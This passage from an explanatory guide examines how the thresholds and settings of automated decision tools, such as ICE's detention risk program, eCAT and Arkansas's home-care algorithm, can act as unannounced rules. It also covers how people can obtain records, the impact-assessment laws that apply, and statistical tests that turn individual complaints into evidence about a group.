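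The housing company may also have taken its 600 from the software firm's installation guide. If so, each firm can say the other chose the number, so a complainant should ask both firms for the settings and the contract.

### The tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains many people while it tries to deport them. When the law does not require detention, officers are supposed to consider whether each person might flee or endanger anyone. Since about 2013, a program called the Risk Classification Assessment has scored people on both risks and recommended what to do. At first it could recommend release, release on bond, detention, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017, according to the complaint as Judge Hellerstein summarised it in *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020). *ICE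 Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (Above the Law, 2018) reported that an ICE spokesman confirmed the 2017 change to Reuters and noted that staff could override the program.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of the 2017 change. He used regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden shift in results on the date of a change. The people ICE arrested were unlikely to become more dangerous overnight on 5 June 2017, so a shift on that date probably came from the software. He found that releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent, which means that about 50 people in every thousand stayed in detention who would otherwise have been released.

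Officers' power to override the program did not protect detainees. Before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the program's recommendations to release, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. After the change, the program recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, yet officers rejected those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone.

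The estimate covers more than one change. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds on the same day, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the missing recommendation from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores. His data had no demographic information, so he could not tell whether some nationalities fared worse than others. His figures are still much better evidence than Above the Law's statement that the change caused detentions to triple in 2017. If ICE was already refusing release in about 90 per cent of decisions, no change to the software could have tripled that share.

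In New York the fall was much steeper. Hausman analysed data from the city's ICE office for a lawsuit brought by detainees. Between January 2013 and early June 2017, the office released about 29 per cent of the people it arrested, with or without bond. From then until September 2019 it released under 2 per cent. Among people whom the program rated a low risk on both counts, the office released 409 of 874 before the change and 12 of 322 after it. These figures compare whole periods, so they include the effect of anything else that changed. The detainees alleged that the New York office had also adopted an unwritten policy of releasing nobody.

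ICE denied that any such policy existed. Judge Hellerstein inferred one from the numbers, saying that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows", and ordered the office to stop following it while the case continued. The parties settled in 2022, but in March 2025 the detainees' lawyers alleged that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody in the previous 14 months, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025). The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that a judge has since ordered ICE to comply with the settlement. ICE's policy did not depend on the software alone, so restoring the release option would probably not have been enough to end it.

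### Limiting the reasons staff can give

Software can also restrict how staff reach a decision while leaving every outcome available. The US Social Security Administration has used the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, nationwide since 2009 to guide the examiners who first decide claims for disability benefits. Its purpose was to treat applicants alike wherever they lived, according to *The Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT)* (2014), a post on a disability claims blog. eCAT leads the examiner screen by screen through the five-step test set out in regulations. It then produces a standard explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

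Software can prevent examiners from using reasoning that the regulations allow. Eli Talbert, the data scientist who wrote the Tech Policy Press article on algorithms that become rules, thinks this problem deserves more attention. If the regulations allow an examiner to reason in two ways but the screens have room for only one, the explanation won't mention the other. A judge who reads it will assume that the examiner didn't find the missing reasoning persuasive. Talbert's example is an update that prevented examiners from "inadvertently" using one of the agency's vocational rules to decide a claim. The agency changed the software but not the regulation.

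This is much weaker evidence than Hausman's. If examiners had been using the rule by mistake, the update may only have made them follow the regulation. Talbert also gives no figure for how many claims it affected. Some examiners used another system, DCPS, for which an archived Social Security Administration instruction has separate directions. Showing that eCAT changed policy would require comparing decisions before and after an update, as Hausman did for ICE.

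### When a setting counts as a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act does not require public comment on a federal agency's internal procedures or general statements of policy, and agencies tend to classify their software as one or the other. For example, the Internal Revenue Service has described its predictive models as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback.

Courts don't always accept the label, and they ask, among other things, whether the agency's action binds its staff in practice. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the board had published a table that set the months a prisoner should serve according to the severity of the offence and a score. A federal appeals court called the scoring "purely mechanical" and held that the public should have had a chance to comment. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the same court reached a similar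 conclusion about the contamination levels at which the Food and Drug Administration would act. In *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required "appropriate" fences around dangerous animals, and officials had used an internal memo to set the height at eight feet. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the more specific such a number is, the harder it is to see it as merely spelling out what the law already meant.

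An agency may reply that its staff can override the software. In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency called a model for predicting levels of hazardous waste one of many tools. The court required public comment anyway, and Hellerstein's opinion notes that the agency had made 4 exceptions in 100 cases. In another case he cites, a regulator had used a schedule of fines more than 300 times and claimed to have departed from it in 8. A record of overrides is therefore one of the most useful documents a challenger can get. ICE officers virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain, so their practice would fit well with these cases.

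The outcome is still hard to predict. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, describe a case in which the Environmental Protection Agency promised a whole group of livestock farms that it would not take enforcement action while it worked out how to measure their emissions. An appeals court found that this was not such a rule. Engstrom and Ho expect this body of law to hold some systems to account and miss others for no good reason. They also oppose public comment on every algorithm, because it would discourage agencies from adopting useful technology. They would rather agencies have people decide a random sample of cases without the software and compare the results.

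Talbert tries to draw a narrower line. He would make agencies disclose a system's core design, and consider whether significant changes to it need public comment, if it meets three conditions:

1. Staff must use it in decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other protected interests.
2. Its design limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them across cases.
3. That design becomes part of the official record that courts review.

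ICE's program may not meet the condition about the record, because an immigration judge who hears a request for release decides it afresh, so gaps in the officer's reasoning don't necessarily limit the judge. Yet Talbert calls ICE's change a stronger example than eCAT because it removed an outcome altogether, so it would be odd if his test covered only eCAT.

Thresholds are a bigger problem for Talbert's test. It excludes "threshold adjustments" that neither alter the reasoning available to staff nor materially affect the distribution of outcomes. Suppose a federal housing agency raises its threshold from 600 to 620 and refuses 400 more people as a result. That effect is material, so the exclusion does not cover the change. But staff still compare a score with a number, so the new threshold closes off no line of reasoning and does not meet the test's conditions either. The agency might also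 not know that the effect was material until it had compared the results, and a modest rise in refusals could fall almost entirely on group B.

In older cases, courts treated parole scores and contamination limits as rules because these numbers settled cases in advance. Mulligan and Bamberger apply the same reasoning to the cut-offs in risk scores and to Rekognition's threshold. They consider a threshold one of the settings most likely to need public comment, which seems right, since the harm often comes from where the threshold is set.

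### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Disabled people in Arkansas won a case on similar grounds under state law. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of help with dressing, bathing and other daily tasks the state's Medicaid programme would give each person. The Department of Human Services then replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into "resource utilization groups". Several recipients with severe physical disabilities sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent.

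In 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours, because the plaintiffs were likely to win, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. It also held that they could challenge the rule without first going through the department's own appeals. The court did not rule that the algorithm was unlawful, although people sometimes cite the decision that way. The trial judge, Wendell Griffen, issued the final ruling on 14 May 2018. He found that the department had not given the public adequate notice, and barred it from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule properly.

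The department responded by passing an emergency rule that allowed it to carry on. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt. The supreme court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two in April 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. By then the department had already restarted the rulemaking, this time taking public comments and holding five hearings around the state, and Griffen had lifted his ban in October 2018. When he lifted it, almost 2,400 people were waiting for the department to process their applications, although the plaintiffs' lawyer said the department could have gone back to using nurses.

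The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the formula was inaccurate or that it had got any one person's needs wrong, which made the case much easier to win. But the department could fix the fault by following the procedure, and it then brought back the same algorithm. The hearings did have some effect. Disabled people testified to legislators that their hours had become inadequate, and the public health committees of both houses recommended rejecting the rule. A subcommittee still approved it, but its chairman told the witnesses that this was "not the system we want", according to the same newspaper's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

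The department switched to a new assessment in January 2019. Within about four months, roughly 30 people had told Legal Aid of Arkansas that it had removed them from the programme altogether, and Legal Aid's lawyers were helping them appeal one by one.

### Getting the documents

Public registers are the easiest place to start. A US executive order of 2020 required federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The UK government has a public register of algorithmic tools, and the EU's AI Act provides for a database in which public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use. Early coverage was poor. The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that most of the inventories it examined had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and the UK register had only 33 records in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

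Even a full register would miss some important systems. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, and eCAT is largely a sequence of forms, so an agency could reasonably leave either off a list of AI. An entry that describes a tool's purpose may also omit its threshold and the options that staff no longer see.

Freedom-of-information requests can reveal more, but agencies often do not have what people ask for. Mulligan and Bamberger describe a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how they would judge whether it had worked. Others refused because the supplier claimed trade secrets or because they feared that people would game the system.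 A reply that no record exists can still help a challenger, because American courts expect an agency to show that it had reasons for an important choice at the time.

It took years of requests to uncover the ICE program. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first paper to publish the program's method, eight years after ICE began relying on it. The New York Civil Liberties Union requested records of the program's changes and results in July 2018 and had to sue to get them. The records it obtained supported the detainees' case in 2020. They included the dates of decisions, the program's recommendations and what officers did with them. Someone making a request should probably ask for these records before the source code, which would not have shown how rarely officers disagreed with the program.

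Freedom-of-information laws generally do not apply to the housing company. If the company sold its services to a city, an applicant could ask the city for the contract and any settings the city held. Otherwise, she depends on what the company chooses to publish or a regulator makes it hand over, unless she can sue and persuade the court to order disclosure.

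## Assessing the rule before it is used

ICE's detainees needed records requests and a lawsuit to find out what the 2017 change to the agency's risk program had done. ICE could have found out beforehand by running a few thousand old cases through the new version. An impact assessment is meant to make an organisation do this kind of testing before it adopts a rule.

There is also a statistical reason to assess the rule early. Once the housing company starts refusing people who score below 600, it will never learn whether they would have paid their rent, because they will rent elsewhere. If the rule wrongly turns away reliable tenants, the company's later records won't show it. Its records from before it used the model are probably the best evidence it will ever have.

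### What the company should have seen before fixing 600

The assessor starts by writing down the specific decision and its alternatives. For example, the decision may be to refuse any tenant who scores below 600 on a model that treats late rent the same as unpaid rent. "Buy tenant-scoring software" would be too vague. The alternatives include another threshold, another prediction target, a larger deposit for people with middling scores, and no model at all.

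The next step is to list the people affected. The list should include groups A and B and the segment with short credit histories. It should also include some people whose data the company will never process, such as the children who would live in the flat, people who don't apply because their neighbours were refused, and residents of the town whose council must house the families turned away.

The assessor then estimates what each option would do. Suppose that until last year the company let flats to almost anyone who could pay a deposit, so it has payment records for tenants of every sort. The assessor takes 10,000 of these tenants, in the same mix of groups A and B as this year's applicants, and scores them as if they were applying now.

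| Option | Pass rate, A and B | Excess refusals in B | Punctual payers refused | Accepted, but pay late | Accepted, but leave rent unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 640 | 48% and 29% | 380 | 1,520 | 60 | 40 |
| Threshold of 600 | 60% and 42% | 360 | 600 | 310 | 90 |
| Threshold of 560 | 70% and 53% | 340 | 100 | 770 | 150 |
| Threshold of 600, predicting only unpaid rent | 62% and 57% | 100 | 440 | 640 | 60 |

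Moving the threshold mainly changes how many punctual payers the company refuses. Changing the target narrows the gap between the groups far more and also reduces the number of tenants who leave rent unpaid, but the company has to chase 330 more people who pay late. If each of them costs £40 in reminders and staff time, that comes to £13,200 a year. Real trade-offs will seldom be this favourable, but the company cannot know whether its own is until it has calculated the figures.

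Consultation can supply the reason for a pattern, which the table usually lacks. A tenants' group might explain that the town's largest employer pays wages on the fifth, while rent is due on the first. The company could then move the due date, an option nobody had thought of.

Somebody with authority over the rule then has to choose an option, sign the decision and explain why they rejected the others. The company should publish the table and the reasons. It should also say in advance what will trigger a new assessment, such as a new version of the model, any change to the threshold, or a gap of more than eight percentage points between the groups' pass rates once the system is running. A fixed date is also useful, in case nobody notices the other triggers.

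### What the law asks for

None of the main legal models expressly requires an organisation to compare thresholds. They also differ a good deal in what they do require.

| Model | Who must assess | What they must publish | Who reviews it | Can a bad result stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force for new systems since April 2020 | Federal departments | The completed assessment | An expert, for all but the lowest-impact systems | Indirectly: the highest-impact systems need Treasury Board approval |
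| GDPR Article 35, in force since May 2018 | Public and private organisations whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | Nothing | The regulator, but only if the organisation reports a high risk it cannot reduce | Yes, if the regulator forbids the processing |
| AI Act Article 27, due to apply from 2 December 2027 | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | A summary, for public authorities | An authority receives the results but does not have to approve them | Article 27 does not say so |
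| US Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 | Federal agencies using "high-impact" AI | Summaries of waivers, but not the assessment | Someone in the agency who did not build the system | Yes, if required safeguards are missing and nobody grants a waiver |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024, repealed before it took effect | Public and private deployers | No assessment | The state attorney general, on request | No |

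Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire of about a hundred questions. The resulting score puts a system at one of four levels, and higher levels bring heavier duties. The requirement covers simple rule-based software as well as machine learning, so a scheme like Robodebt would need an assessment. But the score mostly reflects how serious the decision is and what precautions the department has taken, so a department would probably get the same score whether its cutoff for refusing people was 560 or 600.

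Article 35 of the GDPR almost certainly covers the housing company if it operates in the EU, and the UK has kept its own version. The company must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights, and review the assessment if the risk changes. It must seek the views of the people whose data it uses, or of their representatives, only "where appropriate". The regulator can stop a system under this law, but it may never hear of the assessment, because a company that decides it has dealt with the risks does not have to submit it. These rules may change, because the EU is also considering a wider Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. Mondaq, a legal news site, expected negotiations to run well into 2027.

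The AI Act covers groups more directly. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the deployer to describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, and which "categories of natural persons and groups" its use is likely to affect. The deployer must identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, explain who will oversee the system, and say what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The article does not limit the affected groups to people whose data the system processes. However, the deployer does not have to consider alternatives, and it carries out the assessment only for the first use of the system. After that, it must update the information if it considers that something has changed.

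The housing company might fall under Article 27 in either of two ways. The European Commission's *Recital 96* names housing among the public-interest tasks that private firms may carry out, which probably covers a landlord providing social housing but perhaps not an ordinary commercial one. The Article also applies to systems that evaluate creditworthiness, which arguably include those that predict missed rent.

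A company that the Article covers may still be able to avoid it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation that postponed these duties. Under its transitional rule, a system already on the market before the new start date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, points out that this gives firms a reason to introduce systems before December 2027. A later move from 600 to 620 would probably not count as a significant change of design, even though it could lead to hundreds more refusals. Public authorities, however, must bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030.

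Under the same regulation, a deployer may now answer parts of Article 27 by referring to its GDPR assessment or copying from it. This is sensible where the two require the same information. EDRi worries that deployers will refer to the GDPR document and skip the rest, such as harm that comes from the design of a system rather than its use of personal data. The AI Office, the EU body that helps to enforce the Act, is supposed to write a template, and could use it to prevent this by asking for figures by group. In November 2025 the European Commission listed the template as still in preparation.

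To produce such figures, a company needs to know who belongs to which group, but European law restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnicity and health. Article 4a, added to the regulation for this reason, lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. It limits access to the data and requires them to delete it afterwards. For deployers this is optional, because the article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

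The memorandum applies to American federal agencies when the output of an AI system is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Before using such a system, the agency must test it and document its purpose, expected benefits, data quality and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, though an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The memorandum does not apply to private landlords, and a later administration can withdraw it because it is an instruction from the president's budget office.

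### Colorado gives up on assessments

Some private American companies already have to assess their rules. California's privacy regulations, in force since 1 January 2026, require many businesses to carry out a risk assessment when they use automated technology for significant decisions, including those about housing. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems, including landlords, to carry out an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification, but the state dropped this requirement before it began. The governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, and the 2024 Act had been due to take effect on 30 June, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump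 administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not require any assessment. From 1 January 2027, deployers must tell people that they use automated technology in important decisions, including decisions about renting a home. After a refusal, they must explain the technology's role within 30 days. The applicant can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay the start date.

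Colorado has thus replaced a duty to examine the rule with a right to an individual appeal. The law describes that appeal well. The reviewer must have training, look at the primary evidence, avoid deferring to the system's output, and have authority to override the decision. But the reviewer cannot change the threshold, so an appeal by the woman who scored 585 will still fail if her file is accurate.

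A few parts of the new law may help people who challenge a rule. Providers must notify deployers of important updates, including changes to default settings. Both must keep records of their compliance for three years, and these may include version numbers and change logs. But only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one person's time.

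### What happens in practice

Many organisations that ought to assess their systems don't. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in October 2024 that Dutch government bodies had not weighed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they used, and had entered only about 5 per cent of their systems in the public register. In Canada, departments had published only around twenty assessments by 2024, although a register compiled by the researcher Joanna Redden listed some 300 uses of automation in government. Those figures do not give a completion rate, because the Canadian rule covers only systems that help make administrative decisions and exempts older ones, but it still seems unlikely that twenty was close to the number required.

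There is less evidence about the quality of assessments. EDRi asserts that the vast majority of organisations concentrate on data security in their GDPR assessments and neglect other rights, but gives no figures. ECNL, a non-profit law centre that contributed to EDRi's paper, adds in *AI Omnibus* that organisations do not publish these assessments, which would explain the lack of figures.

The clearest case of an assessment changing the outcome comes from Amsterdam. The city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate for errors and fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in 2025. In tests, the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. The developers adjusted the training data, but when they tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was biased against different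 groups. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers. After these results, the city abandoned the model.

Amsterdam had also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who opposed the whole project. The city went ahead with the trial anyway, and stopped the system only after seeing the trial's numbers. One case cannot show how often this happens, and Amsterdam was unusually willing, having spent years trying to build a fair model.

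Ofqual's assessment of its A-level grading algorithm was less successful. It consulted the public in April 2020, received more than 12,000 responses, and tested several versions of the algorithm. Its analysis found no evidence that the chosen version had introduced bias against any demographic group. But comparing averages between demographic groups would not reveal how a school's past results limited its best pupils' grades. Ofqual also published the full technical account on the day the results came out, too late for anyone outside to find the problem beforehand. An assessment covers only what its designers think to check, so people outside the organisation need to see a draft.

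Private AI companies tend to consult late and on small matters. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) draws on interviews in which practitioners described "narrowly scoped, rapid input consultations". Companies usually asked about a particular component, such as the user interface, and seldom about what problem the product should solve. In one more ambitious exercise, Anthropic recruited about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. Cohen and Suzor worry that the company still chooses the questions and decides whether to act on the answers. The housing company could hold a well-attended meeting about the wording of its refusal letters without ever mentioning 600.

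### Whether it is worth having a record

The most common complaint about impact assessments is that organisations assess their own systems. A company that has already paid for a system wants to find it acceptable. The Canadian questionnaire even lowers a department's impact score if the department reports enough precautions. The assessment can then become little more than filling in a form, which EDRi fears will happen under the AI Act.

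Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, raises a different objection, that existing laws overlook harms that are small in each instance but build up. If ten landlords in a town buy the same model, each may reasonably assume that an applicant they refuse can rent elsewhere, but all ten will refuse the same people. Lu wants developers to assess such harms. This makes sense because a developer knows how many landlords it supplies, while the landlords may not. Lu accepts that assessments tend to look at people collectively and miss individual differences, so she would also keep individual rights.

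Affected people also have little power to enforce the duty. Under the AI Act they can complain to an authority, but Article 27 is not on the Act's list of breaches that carry set fines, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends on national law. In Britain, public bodies have a continuing duty to consider how their policies affect equality. Tennison (2024), in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, tests that duty on an imagined case in which London's Metropolitan Police use past crime figures to decide where to send patrols. The patrols go mostly to areas with many ethnic minority residents, who are then searched more often. According to lawyers she commissioned from the firm AWO, the police could consider this effect properly and still lawfully carry on. Residents could seek judicial review, but they would generally have to apply within three months, pay at least £20,000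 to £30,000, and expect no damages if they won.

Defenders reply that even a poor assessment leaves a record, with somebody's name on it, that a later challenger can use. For example, in the English case *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), Bridges challenged the police's use of live facial recognition in public places. The Court of Appeal found the force's data protection assessment deficient because it rested on the mistaken assumption that the technology did not infringe the right to privacy. The court also held that the force had breached its equality duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Bridges won on this point without having to prove that the software was biased.

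Robodebt also supports the defenders' case. The legal advice of December 2014 was a kind of assessment. It did not stop the scheme, but documents from inside the government later helped the group members get a much larger settlement.

A company whose lawyers expect a court to read the assessment will write it as blandly as possible, or ask for any table with unfavourable results to be left out. Laws could reduce this problem by specifying which figures to report, such as pass rates by group at three thresholds, so that an omission would be obvious. Article 77 of the AI Act already lets equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. They would learn much more from these figures than from several pages of assurances.

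### Tennison, Lubin and people outside the data

Tennison, who founded the campaign group Connected by Data, wants assessments to cover effects on communities and society, and organisations to consult the people a system affects, even if it never uses their data. In her simplest example, a satellite navigation app uses data about drivers and traffic to send drivers down a quiet residential street to avoid a jam. The residents get the noise, pollution and danger, but they are not "data subjects", the people whom data protection law requires organisations to consider consulting. Each resident may suffer too little harm to sue, although their combined harm is considerable.

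She uses the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's distinction between harm to individuals, to a particular community and to society. If software for sorting CVs rejects women for engineering jobs, it harms the women who applied. It also harms women as a group, including those who never applied, because fewer of them work in the profession, and it makes society less equal. A GDPR assessment of the software might consider only the harm to applicants.

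Tennison rates compulsory consultation as highly feasible because public bodies already have established ways of doing it, and she suggests starting with those bodies. She is more doubtful about giving communities a right to control data, including a right to refuse consent. Her three imaginary cases concern the police patrols, rail fares that rise with demand, and a social media company that removes lawful posts. She notes that none of them would require consent if the law copied the GDPR's exceptions for public tasks, legal duties and legitimate interests.

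Asaf Lubin, another legal scholar, objects that collective data rights may create "unjust collectives", in which the majority's interests override those of a minority. Tennison agrees that groups within a community may have conflicting interests, but replies that data and AI already tend to work best for the majority, and that collective rights are meant to give minorities a way to protect themselves. According to Tennison, Lubin also worries that advocates present collective rights as competing with individual ones. She sees the two as complementary, since neither can replace the other.

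That reply explains why people want the rights, but not what would happen once they had them. Suppose the housing company consults its existing tenants. Most belong to group A, all of them already have a flat, and many would like neighbours who never fall behind with the rent. They might well vote for a threshold of 640, which has the most excess refusals of any option in the table. Cohen and Suzor describe the same weakness in companies' polls of their users, where the majority may not recognise a threat that falls mainly on a marginalised group. They add that giving extra weight to strong preferences in a vote does not solve this if the majority feels strongly too.

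Lubin's objection is therefore strongest against a right to decide. It is weaker against a right to be consulted, because an assessor can report each group's views separately and the company can be required to respond to the group that stands to lose most. Tennison would require decision-making bodies to take account of minority groups' rights, but leaves open how those groups should be represented. Group B may have a community organisation that can speak for it, but people with less than two years of credit history have no such organisation, and most of them do not know that the model puts them in a segment.

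## Turning individual reports into evidence about a group

People who don't know they belong to a segment can still complain about what happened to them. If somebody collects their complaints, along with a few facts about each person, the segment may become visible even though none of its members could have described it.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) worked out how much a collection of individual reports can prove. They imagine a database for a single system, such as one bank's lending algorithm, where anyone who thinks the system has harmed them can file a report. Nobody has to prove their own case, because each report is only one small piece of evidence about the rule the system applies. The best-known AI incident databases, by contrast, mostly gather news stories about AI of every kind, so counting their entries reveals little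 about any one system.

### Comparing two shares

The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the reference population, meaning everyone the system could have harmed. For the housing company, that population is all 10,000 applicants, of whom group B makes up 20 per cent. Whoever runs the database chooses a factor, beta, and tests whether the group's share of the reports is more than beta times its share of the population. With a beta of 1.2, the test checks whether group B sent more than 24 per cent of the reports.

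If everyone the company refused filed a report, Group B would send 1,160 of the 4,360 reports, or 26.6 per cent, which is 1.33 times its share of applicants. The factor would be about the same if only one in ten filed, as long as both groups were equally likely to file.

They may not be equally likely, and a group can be over-represented simply because its members complain more readily. To allow for this, Dai and colleagues use a report-to-harm ratio, which is the number of reports from a group divided by the number of its members who suffered the harm. They also use relative risk, which is a group's rate of harm divided by the rate for the whole population. A group's reporting rate is its rate of harm multiplied by its report-to-harm ratio. By Bayes' rule, its share of reports divided by its share of the population equals its reporting rate divided by everybody's. Together these give:

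share of reports ÷ share of population = relative risk × (group's report-to-harm ratio ÷ average report-to-harm ratio)

If the left-hand side is at least beta, and the group's report-to-harm ratio is at most b times the average, then the group's relative risk must be at least beta divided by b.

If everyone who was refused is equally likely to report, b is 1 and group B's relative risk is 1.33. The refusal rates confirm this, since the company refused 58 per cent of group B and 43.6 per cent of all applicants, including group B. Compared with group A alone, group B's relative risk would be 1.45. But if group B might over-report by as much as 25 per cent, we can conclude only that its relative risk is at least 1.33 divided by 1.25, or about 1.06. If it might over-report by a third, we can no longer conclude that the company refused group B more often than average. We cannot determine b from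 the reports alone, so the company's lawyers would argue about its value.

Dai and colleagues also derive a bound on the actual rate of harm, which needs separate assumptions about true and false reports. Suppose a group is over-represented among reports by a factor of 1.5, its harmed members report at twice the population's average rate, and its unharmed members report at the average rate. Then at least half of the group must have suffered the harm, whatever happened to everyone else.

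### Checking after every report

Reports arrive over months, and whoever runs the database will want to check the data as they come in. An ordinary significance test is designed for a single check after all the data have been collected, so if it allows a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, that risk applies only to that one check. Group B's share of the reports will vary by chance, and each further check adds to the risk of a false alarm. Someone who tests after every report for long enough will almost certainly get a statistically significant result even if nothing is wrong.

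A sequential test keeps the risk at 5 per cent however often anyone checks the reports. One version that Dai and colleagues adapt works like a gambler who starts with £1. Before each report arrives, the gambler bets that it will come from group B, at odds that would be fair if the group sent exactly 24 per cent of reports. If the group's true share is 24 per cent or less, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty. Reaching £20 at any point is therefore good evidence that the group is over-represented. A simpler version counts the group's reports and compares the total with a limit that allows for repeated checks.

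Testing many groups creates a similar problem. Someone who tests 115 fairly treated groups, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm for each, should expect about six false alarms. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of groups, so each gambler has to reach £2,300 rather than £20. This takes only about two and a half times as many reports, because winnings compound.

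Even so, detecting a disparity like group B's takes many reports. With ideal stakes, the gambler's method would need roughly 240 reports to show that group B is over-represented at all. It would need about 1,650 to show that the group is over-represented by a factor of more than 1.2, because 26.6 per cent is only slightly above the 24 per cent threshold. If the database also tested 114 other groups, it would need about 4,260 reports, and the company refuses only 4,360 people a year. When two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the tests tend to detect the larger one first.

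### Heart inflammation and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on real reports from the American government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Covid-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and the risk is highest in young men. Doctors noticed individual cases early in 2021, but only later studies confirmed which patients were most at risk. VAERS already held many of the relevant reports. Dai and colleagues went through its myocarditis reports in the order they had arrived, dividing patients into 29 groups by age and sex. They set beta at 2, assuming that no group makes false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate, and then tried 2.5 and 3.

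Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. This took between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the version and on beta, so the test would have flagged them between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Boys aged 12 to 17 would have followed after 241 to 612 reports, in May or early June. Regulators did not authorise the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

This is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The disparity was much larger than group B's, and the law requires health professionals and manufacturers to submit certain reports, so the system did not depend on patients alone. Someone also had to know to look for myocarditis.

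The mortgage experiment is closer to the case of the housing company. Journalists at The Markup had found large racial disparities in American mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took data on 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted it as a harm when a lender refused someone whose debts were low relative to their income. Nobody had collected reports of harm, so they simulated them in three ways. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

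| Who reports a refusal | Reports before first alarm, beta 1.2 | True relative risk of the group flagged | Reports before first alarm, beta 1.8 | True relative risk of the group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

In the third row, most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm, yet the test still identified high-risk groups. It did better than its guarantee. Some groups' report-to-harm ratios were as much as 2.7 times the average, so the test guaranteed a relative risk of only 1.2 divided by 2.7, or about 0.44, which is below the average of 1. A faster, approximate test was less reliable. In one setting it flagged a group after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had a relative risk of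 only 1.05.

Raising beta from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. In one of the 100 orderings used for the last figures in the top row, the test had still found nothing after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low beta and then raising it, which is statistically valid with these tests.

The definition of harm also has a weakness. It counts refusals of financially healthy people as a share of all the group's applicants, so a group could score higher merely because more of its members were financially healthy. A lawyer would want to know how often the lenders refused financially healthy applicants from each group.

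### Silence, guesswork and fake reports

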